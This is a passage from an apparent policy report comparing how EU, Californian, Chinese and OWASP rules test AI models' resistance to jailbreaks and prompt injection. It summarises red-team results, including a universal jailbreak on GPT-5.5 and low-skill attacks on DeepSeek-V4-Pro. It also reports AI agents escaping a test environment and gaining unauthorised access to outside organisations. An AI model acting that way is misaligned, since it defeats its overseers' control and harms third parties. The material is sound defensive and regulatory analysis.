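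The acceptance criteria in clause 11.9 matter most for a buyer, and they too take up less than a page. According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. That is hardly enough space for pass marks that suit both a loan system and a medical scanner, so providers most likely have to set and justify their own under clause 11.9. Punzi and colleagues take that approach in their checklist, where they ask the provider which threshold indicates an appropriate level of cybersecurity and why. If the draft does the same, one supplier could pass with a limit of 5% and another with 20%, as long as each justified its choice.

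Two principles in the draft's introduction govern how to apply all its clauses. Where specific techniques are "not reasonably attainable", Principle 3 allows a provider to use alternative measures that it can justify in its technical documentation. Under Principle 4, the draft "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks".

Principle 4 is realistic, since nobody knows how to build a language model that resists every jailbreak. Principle 3 is also sensible, because a defence that works for an image classifier may not exist for a chatbot. But Principle 3 lets a supplier avoid any technique it finds too expensive or difficult, and the supplier is the first to judge what is reasonably attainable. A buyer should ask which techniques the supplier replaced and see the written justification for each.

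### Who does the assessing

Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Under Article 43, the loan system's supplier would check its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark. No outsider has to attack the system first. An authority can examine the documentation later, and a substantial modification, which might include replacing the model behind the system, requires a new assessment.

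Some providers need an outside assessor, which the Act calls a notified body. A maker of medical devices, for example, needs one if medical device law already requires it. Providers of biometric systems can assess themselves only if they apply harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Citation of prEN 18282 would therefore help determine whether they can sell a system without an outside assessment.

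A supplier that builds on another company's closed model may struggle to assess its own system. Punzi and colleagues point out that the supplier remains responsible for the finished system but may lack technical information about the model inside it. The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, including a duty to inform the companies that build on them. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act does not specify clearly what they must disclose, so a developer might offer only broad warnings about known limitations. The supplier can still test the finished system by attacking it, and the results are the best evidence it can get without the developer's help.

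The bank has lighter duties than the supplier. It must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep logs, even though its choices about tools and permissions can determine how much damage a jailbreak does. The supplier must tell the bank what level of cybersecurity to expect and which foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, could affect it. The bank can use this duty to ask for attack success rates, though the Act doesn't prescribe that measure.

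### The route through the Cyber Resilience Act

A supplier may be able to satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. According to recital 77 of the AI Act, which Punzi and colleagues quote, the supplier of a high-risk system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act may demonstrate compliance by meeting that act's essential cybersecurity requirements. Suppliers then don't have to prove the same security twice, but they must still establish accuracy and robustness under the AI Act.

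The supplier can't use this route to avoid dealing with AI-specific attacks. Under Recital 77, the product's risk assessment should consider data poisoning, adversarial attacks and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. The recital also refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", so the dispute over the applicant's jailbreak also arises under the Cyber Resilience Act. The first European standard supporting that Act was published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

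Nolte and colleagues describe another way to show compliance: certification under the EU's Cybersecurity Act. A certificate counts only for the Article 15 requirements it covers, so a buyer would need to check whether it covers attacks on the model.

### The draft's status and the new deadlines

The public enquiry on prEN 18282 ran from May to July 2026. According to DIN, it closed in Germany on 15 July. Its outcome is unconfirmed. The catalogue entry from the enquiry stage, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, gives a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027, but the Commission would still have to cite the standard after that.

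The published version may differ little from the draft. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the standards for the AI Act. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they can skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry result is positive, in which case they hold comments from the enquiry for the next version. A national body could therefore correctly object that clause 10.6 contains too little about language models, and the clause could still be published unchanged.

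The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as lending and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If CEN and CENELEC publish prEN 18282 on the forecast date, the loan system's supplier will have almost eleven months to test the system against it before Article 15 applies.

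## Rules for the most capable models: the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

The loan system's supplier probably builds on a model that another company trained. Article 15 covers the finished system, but the AI Act has separate rules for the company that trained the model. The strictest apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those advanced enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, so only a few developers have to follow these rules.

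The AI Act's *Article 55* requires these developers to evaluate the model, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber attack. The article doesn't mention jailbreaks, but a developer would struggle to defend adversarial testing of a chatbot if the testing left them out.

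Until a harmonised standard exists, developers can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The EU published one on 10 July 2025, and its Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so signing gives a developer less protection than following a harmonised standard would. A developer that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

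### What the Code requires on jailbreaks

Each signatory writes a framework that explains how it will decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. The framework divides each main risk into tiers, defined mostly by what the model can do, and describes the safeguards each tier needs. Before release, the signatory compares the model with these tiers and leaves a safety margin, partly because people may get around the safeguards. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must not release the model until it has reduced the risk.

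Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safety mitigations to be appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". In the Code's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, so a signatory can't call its safeguards appropriate if they aren't sufficiently robust to jailbreaking. The Code sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", but safeguards are robust enough if they keep the risk acceptable, and the signatory sets the criteria for acceptable risk.

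Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test their safeguards under the same kinds of attack. The amount of testing depends on how much the safety case relies on the safeguards. For example, a developer may have to show that its model won't help anyone make a biological weapon. If the model knows too little biology to help, the developer needs few jailbreak tests, because a jailbreak would release nothing dangerous. But if only refusals and filters keep the model from helping, the developer has to attack them thoroughly.

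Other parts of Appendix 3 make these tests harder to fake:

- Evaluators must use at least state-of-the-art methods, which a fixed list of old jailbreaks would hardly satisfy.
- They must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it.
- They need enough time. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- They need suitable access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

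The Code is also stricter about repeating tests than ISO/IEC 42001 or EN 304 223. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety case, it must redo the full assessment before releasing the change. At least every six months, with a few exceptions, developers must also send an updated report on their most capable models to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The report must include all relevant evaluation results and the limitations of the safeguards.

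All of this concerns systemic risks, of which the Code specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for others. A customer who gets the bank's assistant to write one phishing message has probably not created a systemic risk, so a signatory could leave that jailbreak unfixed and still follow the chapter.

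### Outside evaluators and the two exemptions

Signatories must evaluate the model themselves and also have independent outsiders evaluate it. An evaluator doesn't count as independent if it depends financially on the developer or the developer controls its conclusions. After release, signatories must also give outside researchers free access for testing, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

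A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators (the Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days) and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A developer can also skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must create no materially different risk scenarios and score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no *known* differences, including in safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. This last condition is weak against jailbreaks because if a developer accidentally weakens a model's refusals while retraining it, the capability benchmarks may not change, and nobody will know about the difference unless somebody tests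 for it. The developer must still do its own evaluations, but no outside evaluator has to check for problems it missed.

### Why a security certificate doesn't answer the question

The Code puts jailbreak resistance under Commitment 5, on safety mitigations. Commitment 6, on security mitigations, covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft of the model. Its measures include encrypting the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces), limiting who can access them, and checking the backgrounds of staff. It also calls for frequent red teaming, which tests network and physical access rather than the model's refusals.

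A developer's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate could therefore support its case under Commitment 6, since the standard covers many of the same controls. The Code allows signatories to rely on international standards as far as these cover its provisions. The certificate is almost irrelevant to Measure 5.1. A bank concerned about jailbreaks should ask for the developer's evidence on safety mitigations, because proof of security addresses theft.

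The Code also describes potential model thieves much more precisely than potential jailbreakers. Signatories must decide which attackers their security should stop, and these must include outsiders without state backing. The glossary describes such a group as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. For jailbreaks, the Code requires only that evaluators match the relevant misusers, without describing who those are. One developer could therefore test against an amateur and another against a team of experts, and each could argue that it had chosen the relevant attacker.

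### When a jailbreak becomes a serious incident

A developer has to report a jailbreak only if the model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to serious harm, or if the developer has good reason to suspect that it did. The deadline runs from the day the developer learns of the model's involvement.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
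| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the developer is doing about it. An analysis of the cause, including the inputs used and any safeguards bypassed, can come later. The final report is due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident. The AI Office might therefore learn within five days that a model helped with a cyber attack, but wait weeks to find out that the attacker had jailbroken it.

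If a jailbreak could have led to such harm but didn't, the Code calls it a near miss. Near misses can require a developer to reassess its model, but there is no separate deadline for reporting them.

### Who has signed, and what the AI Office has done

As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The others are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the 21 don't develop models with systemic risk, so their signatures are little help in learning about jailbreaks.

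Meta declined to sign the code, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't on the list of signatories either. Article 55 still applies to any model from these three companies that poses systemic risk and is on the EU market. Bertuzzi also reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

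The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) explains that the office can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines as high as those for breaching Article 15. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. The office also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. The loan system's supplier could use it to report the model's developer for falling short of its duties.

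Two incidents from the summer have since taken up much of the AI Office's attention. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was assessing their replies, and that formal probes could open that month.

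These cases are about agents that got out of control, not users who jailbroke a model. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) says lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to such cases, including whether it covers models that escape during testing. A jailbreak of a released model wouldn't raise that question, but the AI Office would have to decide what "sufficiently robust" means.

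### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The details here follow the text the governor signed in September 2025. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning those that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

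Such a developer must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it and comply with it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The framework must describe how the developer:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
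- applies mitigations and reviews whether they are adequate before release;
- uses third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
- secures unreleased models against theft and tampering;
- incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

The last item brings standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 into the law without requiring any of them. A developer could adopt a standard in full, take a few ideas from it or explain that it prefers its own methods. SB 53 doesn't mention jailbreaks, though they matter for any mitigation that relies on a model's refusals.

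If a developer fails to follow its own framework, California's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The EU's maximum fine is much larger, at 3% of turnover, or €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

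The effect on jailbreak testing depends on what the developer promised. Two invented promises illustrate this:

1. "Before each release, outside experts will spend at least 200 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, and we will not release the model if they find one."
2. "We will conduct red teaming as appropriate."

A developer that made the first promise would break the law if it stopped testing after 50 hours, which the testers' timesheets would prove, or if it released the model after the experts had jailbroken it. The second promise is almost impossible to break. SB 53 makes both promises enforceable but does not set the level of resistance in either, and the developer that promised more takes the greater legal risk.

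A developer can also weaken a promise in its framework without the Attorney General's approval. It has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so customers and journalists can ask why 200 hours became 50.

### Tracing one system card through the rules

In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's own risk thresholds. The framework's April 2025 version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys such a model.

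The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed a universal jailbreak against these safeguards in six hours of expert red teaming. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify that the final ones worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

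| Rule | What this evidence establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55: adversarial testing | OpenAI had the model attacked and documented the result | Nothing on this point, since the article sets no pass mark |
| Code, Measure 5.1: robust safeguards | The version tested fell to experts in six hours | Whether the final version was "sufficiently robust" |
| Code, Appendix 3.3: tests of safeguards | Testers attacked them directly | Whether OpenAI's own later tests were enough |
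| Code, Appendix 3.5: outside evaluators | A qualified outsider took part | Whether its evaluation had to cover the final version |
| Code, Commitment 6: security | Nothing | Everything about theft of the model |
| Code, Commitment 9: incidents | No report due, because the attack was a test | Whether anyone used a similar attack to do harm |
| SB 53: published results | The card discloses the outsider's part and its finding | How much detail a summary needs |
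| SB 53: own framework | OpenAI tested and changed its safeguards before relying on them | Whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

Six hours is a short time, but the testers were skilled specialists, and an ordinary criminal might need far longer or give up. OpenAI also has other defences, such as banning accounts that trigger its monitors. A regulator could still reasonably ask why the last outside test of the safeguards ended in a successful attack and an unverified fix. Under either set of rules, the regulator would have to argue over what "sufficiently" means, because no document specifies how many hours the safeguards should have withstood attack.

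OpenAI deserves credit for making the finding public. A developer that had invited less skilled testers could have published a system card showing fewer problems, and a reader comparing the two cards might have chosen the worse model.

### Should developers set their own thresholds?

As with EN 304 223, the right threshold depends on the harm a model could do, and developers know their models best. A threshold written into law could also go out of date. If the EU had set a maximum success rate for the jailbreaks of July 2025, developers could by now have trained their models to pass that test while newer attacks still worked. Samwald and colleagues describe how best to ensure safety as an evolving challenge, and want to reward developers that find better methods.

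Regulators may not be ready to set numerical requirements either. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit can more easily check whether a developer did what it promised than work out how well each model should resist attack.

One objection to these rules is that they let a developer under pressure to release a model decide how safe it has to be. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. Verification would catch a developer that lied about its tests, but wouldn't help with one that set a low threshold and honestly met it. SB 53 gives developers a reason to set low or vague thresholds, because it penalises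 only broken promises. The Code offers some protection against this because it requires state-of-the-art methods and lets the AI Office challenge a developer's reasoning.

Separate thresholds also make results hard to compare. If one developer reports that experts needed six hours to jailbreak its model and another reports that its filters block 99% of attacks, a buyer can't tell which model is more resistant.

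The stronger case is for regulators to standardise the test before they set a pass mark, and to require every developer to report how far the attackers got. Developers could still argue that their results were good enough for their own models. The Code already describes a thief by headcount, time and budget, and could describe a jailbreaker the same way.

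## China's generative AI standard, which sets numerical pass marks

China's national standard for generative AI sets numerical pass marks, while the EU and California leave developers to decide how well a model must resist misuse. To pass the standard's refusal test, for example, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but the standard doesn't require anyone to try a jailbreak.

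### How a company files a public service

China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require providers to file any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. They file through local offices of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a second filing, with the central regulator, for the algorithms behind the service.

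By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, including 446 that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert counts another 120 in the first four months of 2026. Products that directly call a filed model go through a separate registration with the local regulator. If the bank's assistant were built on a filed model and opened to customers in China, the bank's supplier might only have to register the assistant locally.

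TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the technical document *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) in 2024. Under it, a provider assesses its service against each provision and submits the report when it files. The provider can hire an outside agency or do the assessment itself. If it does its own assessment, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality must sign the report.

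A provider that misses a requirement can still submit a report, in which it explains the failure, describes its plan to fix it, and records the overall result as "partially met". TC260-003 doesn't specify whether the regulator would then reject the filing.

### Which text applies now

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 builds on TC260-003 and took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft it. The catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists it as a recommended standard, as the "T" in its number indicates.

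In practice, a provider that has to file can't easily ignore the standard. China Briefing explains that regulators often use recommended standards as the benchmark for binding laws. The introduction to the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the English translation of GB/T 45654, lists support for filing as one of the standard's purposes. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European industry, similarly described TC260-003 as the yardstick for the security assessment that the Interim Measures require. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates the standards, considers it unclear how closely companies follow them, given the rush to develop new models.

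The 2025 text also changed the formal status of most of the numbers. TC260-003 had the pass marks in its main text. The main text of GB/T 45654 keeps only one of the marks for a model's answers, a minimum of 90% acceptable answers. The refusal rates, sample sizes and question-bank sizes are now in Annex B, which is "for reference", so a provider could use a different refusal test and argue that it still met the standard. But it would still have to meet the main text's requirement that models refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously induce illegal content, and answer all others, with no allowance for mistakes.

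### The three tests

The tests use question banks that the provider writes or collects itself. Annex A lists 31 risks for the questions to cover: eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values" (such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism), nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two kinds of unreliable answer in sensitive services such as medicine.

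| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checking and 1,000 for automated checking | At least 90% acceptable in each | 100 in each |
| Refusing forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Answering permitted questions | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

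An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The 90% rule applies to the model's output before any filter or other software changes it, so a finished service could do better than its model. Annex B also calls for the provider to update the question banks at least once a month. The main text requires a new assessment after an important update to the model, though the standard doesn't define "important". EN 304 223 only recommends testing again.

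The standard limits how often a model may refuse permitted questions because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the forbidden ones. The standard doesn't give this reason, but its choice of permitted questions fits. They have to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, among other subjects, which are topics a cautious provider might block altogether. A model that refuses any question that names a political leader would do well on the second test and badly on the third.

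The standard makes an exception for specialised models. The bank's supplier could decide that its assistant should not discuss history and leave history out of the permitted question bank, but it would then have to cover history in the forbidden question bank.

### What the standard requires on attacks

The Chinese text of *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025) doesn't use the usual Chinese terms for "jailbreak" or "prompt injection". Clause 5.3 comes closest, requiring providers to monitor inputs continuously for malicious attacks, "such as injection attacks, data theft, and adversarial attacks" in the English translation. The last category easily covers jailbreaks. The clause improves on TC260-003, whose examples were all common web attacks: denial-of-service, cross-site scripting and injection.

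But under Annex B, the assessor checks clause 5.3 by reading the provider's monitoring policy, its plan for detecting malicious inputs, and its logs. The assessor doesn't have to test the detection by sending the model malicious inputs.

The question banks also do not have to contain adversarially worded questions. Annex B specifies how many questions there must be on each risk, and in which languages and media, but not how to phrase them. A provider could add jailbreaks to the forbidden bank, but has a good reason not to, because they would make the test much harder to pass. The standard suggests, as one possible training measure, a bank of questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs". Jailbreaks fit that description well, but a provider can choose other measures.

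Providers must also screen what users type and publish a rule for suspending those who repeatedly enter illegal or harmful content. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, while GB/T 45654 lets each provider choose. A strict limit would hinder an attacker who needs many attempts, but only if the filter detects those attempts, and jailbreakers often write their prompts to look harmless.

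The Chinese word in the standard's title can mean either "safety" or "security". CSET's translators chose "safety", although the drafters' own English title uses "security". They judged that the standard mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse, and its tests support that judgment.

### What 15 failures in 300 leave open

To pass the second test with the minimum sample, a model has to refuse at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions. The 15 it may answer can all concern the same subject. Suppose the bank has 500 questions, 20 of which ask for content that promotes terrorism. A random sample of 300 will include about 12 of these on average, so a model that answers all the terrorism questions and refuses the rest will usually pass.

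A model can also pass by luck. One that fails on 7% of forbidden questions has about a 10% chance of passing on a random sample of 300, and the standard doesn't prevent a provider from drawing another sample after a bad result.

Still, the test gives a buyer some information. A model that passes will refuse most plain requests for something in the question bank, and most people who ask for forbidden things probably ask plainly. An adaptive attacker, however, rewords a refused question until the model answers. The 285 refusals don't show how many of those questions the model would keep refusing under repeated rewording, and even a low success rate per attempt adds up over many attempts.

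### Chinese models under attack

Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) came closest to the missing test in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*. They wrote 3,100 questions based on TC260-003's 31 risks, asked them plainly, and then combined questions of this kind with typical jailbreaks.

DeepSeek-V3 gave unsafe answers to between 4.5% and 14.1% of questions asked in Chinese without jailbreaks, depending on the category. The average across the four categories scored was about 9%, just within the standard's 10% limit. In English, the average was about 13%. With jailbreaks, the rate reached 95% to 100% for many risks.

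Tencent's Hunyuan averaged about 4% on the plain questions and 1.9% with jailbreaks. Both models would have met the 90% rule in Chinese if these questions had been the official bank, though Hunyuan resisted the jailbreaks and the other model barely did. The jailbreaks were a fixed set, so Hunyuan's result doesn't show how it would do against an attacker who adapted to its defences.

DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did worse than V3 on plain questions and typically failed 80% to 90% of the time under attack in Chinese. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had already found that R1 failed on all 50 common jailbreak prompts they tried.

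These models are old by now, but a test of a newer one had a similar result. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine reported in *Security Stress Test* on DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. The model refused every direct request for help with cyber attacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the researchers used three attacks that needed little skill, it complied 98% to 100% of the time in every area and kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

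The fastest attack took about 15 minutes and succeeded every time. It was a jailbreak that somebody had shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new one. The other two attacks took about 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time. Both relied on controls that programmers have when they connect to a model directly but that chat app users normally don't.

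This doesn't prove that DeepSeek's filed service failed the standard. Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official programming interface rather than running the model on their own computers, but they don't report whether that interface is the service DeepSeek filed in China. The standard covers programming interfaces as well as chat apps, and a filed app might have extra filters that would stop the public jailbreak. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it. The standard's input screening and suspension rules don't apply to someone who runs it privately, because that person isn't providing a service to the public.

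None of the standard's 31 risks specifically concerns cyber attacks or weapons of mass destruction, although the list includes the promotion of terrorism and a catch-all for other illegal content. TC260-003 contained a passage directing providers to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for them, and GB/T 45654 omits the passage. A provider could therefore reach every pass mark without asking its model any questions about making a pathogen.

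The FAR.AI test shows that a model can reliably refuse direct requests yet have almost no resistance to jailbreaks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored five points above the standard's pass mark for refusing direct requests.

### Adding attacks to the question bank

Other organisations already run the kind of test that GB/T 45654 lacks. The *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024), from the World Digital Technology Academy, an international body, measures attack success rates for a range of attack methods, but it isn't a Chinese national standard. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, began testing models against adversarial attacks in 2024 and has since reported a 200% increase in harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

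Newer national standards may go further. AI security was the main theme of SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), and China Briefing describes a draft standard for classifying the security of AI applications. It is not confirmed whether either will lead to a required jailbreak test.

TC260 could extend the existing standard fairly easily by requiring providers to ask the 300 forbidden questions a second time, combined with current jailbreaks, and report both refusal rates. Plenty of test material is available in Chinese. *JailBench* (2025) contains 10,800 queries and got past ChatGPT's safeguards 73.86% of the time.

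Any list of jailbreaks would go out of date, and monthly updates would only partly help because each provider would choose its own updates. But even an outdated list can catch a careless release. The jailbreak that defeated DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 15 minutes was one that DeepSeek could have found on social media.

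## OWASP's lists and the AIUC-1 certificate, which require attacks to be tested

China's standard sets pass marks but does not require any jailbreak attempts. AIUC-1, a private American certificate for AI agents, requires outsiders to attack the agent at least once every three months, but none of its requirements sets a maximum attack success rate.

### The lists that gave the attacks their names

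Auditors who ask for attack tests need agreed names for the attacks, and many of those names come from OWASP. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the main security risks of software built on language models. Prompt injection has come first in all three editions, the latest published in early August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

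An older version of OWASP's *LLM01* entry treated "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 definition covers any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend, with harmful content among the possible consequences. Under this definition, the customer who gets the bank's assistant to write a phishing message has carried out a prompt injection. The American nonprofit MITRE lists prompt injection and jailbreaking separately in ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques against AI. OWASP (2026) has expanded its cross-references to ATLAS and NIST, which helps testers match entries across the catalogues.

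The 2026 ranking is the first to use records of real incidents as well as a vote among practitioners. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells red teaming, says that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. These records counted for a quarter of the ranking and the vote for the rest. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone.

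OWASP explains the low count by saying that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk. Jailbreaks are also less likely to reach vulnerability databases because several large companies exclude them from their bug bounties.

Excessive agency, giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs, rose from sixth place to third. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan showed that the title of a bug report could compromise releases of Cline, an AI coding tool. The title contained instructions that, if an AI model followed them, could expose the credentials used to publish the software. OWASP advises developers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions,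 and to limit what the model can access when that happens.

OWASP announced a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to Respan, the older list now covers a model that is one component of an application, while the newer one covers systems that use tools, keep memories between sessions and trigger further actions. Both lists apply to the bank's assistant once it can issue refunds.

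### Why "OWASP compliant" has no fixed meaning

A ranked list of risks doesn't specify what a supplier must do about them. The bank's supplier could call its assistant "OWASP compliant" after attacking it for a month, installing a filter, or having its engineers read the list. OWASP describes the lists as a way to raise awareness, but Respan observes that auditors and large buyers treat them as a baseline.

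The numbering also changes between editions. In 2025, LLM06 meant excessive agency, but in 2026 it means unbounded consumption, where an attacker runs up huge costs or overloads a service. A report that a system "passed LLM06" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the year. A tester who can only chat with the assistant can't cover the whole list, because checking for poisoned training data requires access to the supplier's systems. Respan recommends labelling such categories untested rather than counting them as passes.

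OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a better basis for a claim. It contains 191 testable requirements in 12 chapters. As of August 2026, the latest stable version was 1.0, and OWASP was working on 1.01. Each requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, level 2 is for systems that serve customers or handle personal data, and level 3 is for cases such as critical infrastructure and regulated industries.

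A working draft of version 1.0, in OWASP's *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, contains three requirements that bear directly on jailbreaks, though their wording and numbers may differ in the final version:

- **11.1.2 (level 1)** requires a suite of tests, including "red-team prompts, jailbreak probes, disallowed-content checks", to run on every model update or release.
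- **11.1.3 (level 2)** requires an automated evaluator to measure the rate of harmful content and flag "regressions beyond a defined threshold".
- **11.2.4 (level 3)** requires adaptive attacks, "specifically designed to defeat the deployed defenses", to confirm that robustness has not measurably declined between releases.

The first of these is stricter about retesting than EN 304 223. But a supplier at level 2 could meet the first two with a fixed list of old jailbreaks, since only level 3 requires testing with adaptive attacks. A bank could reasonably ask for level 3 because it works in a regulated industry.

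Even level 3 is a weak pass mark, since it compares each release with the one before. If adaptive attacks beat the last version 40% of the time, the new one can pass even if they beat it just as often. The threshold in 11.1.3 has a similar weakness, because the draft doesn't specify a figure.

The final version also addresses hidden instructions. Mark Beard, a consultant at the testing and certification company LRQA, reports in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that this version covers screening the output of outside tools before it reaches an agent's model. At the bank, that could mean checking a merchant's record for instructions before the assistant reads it.

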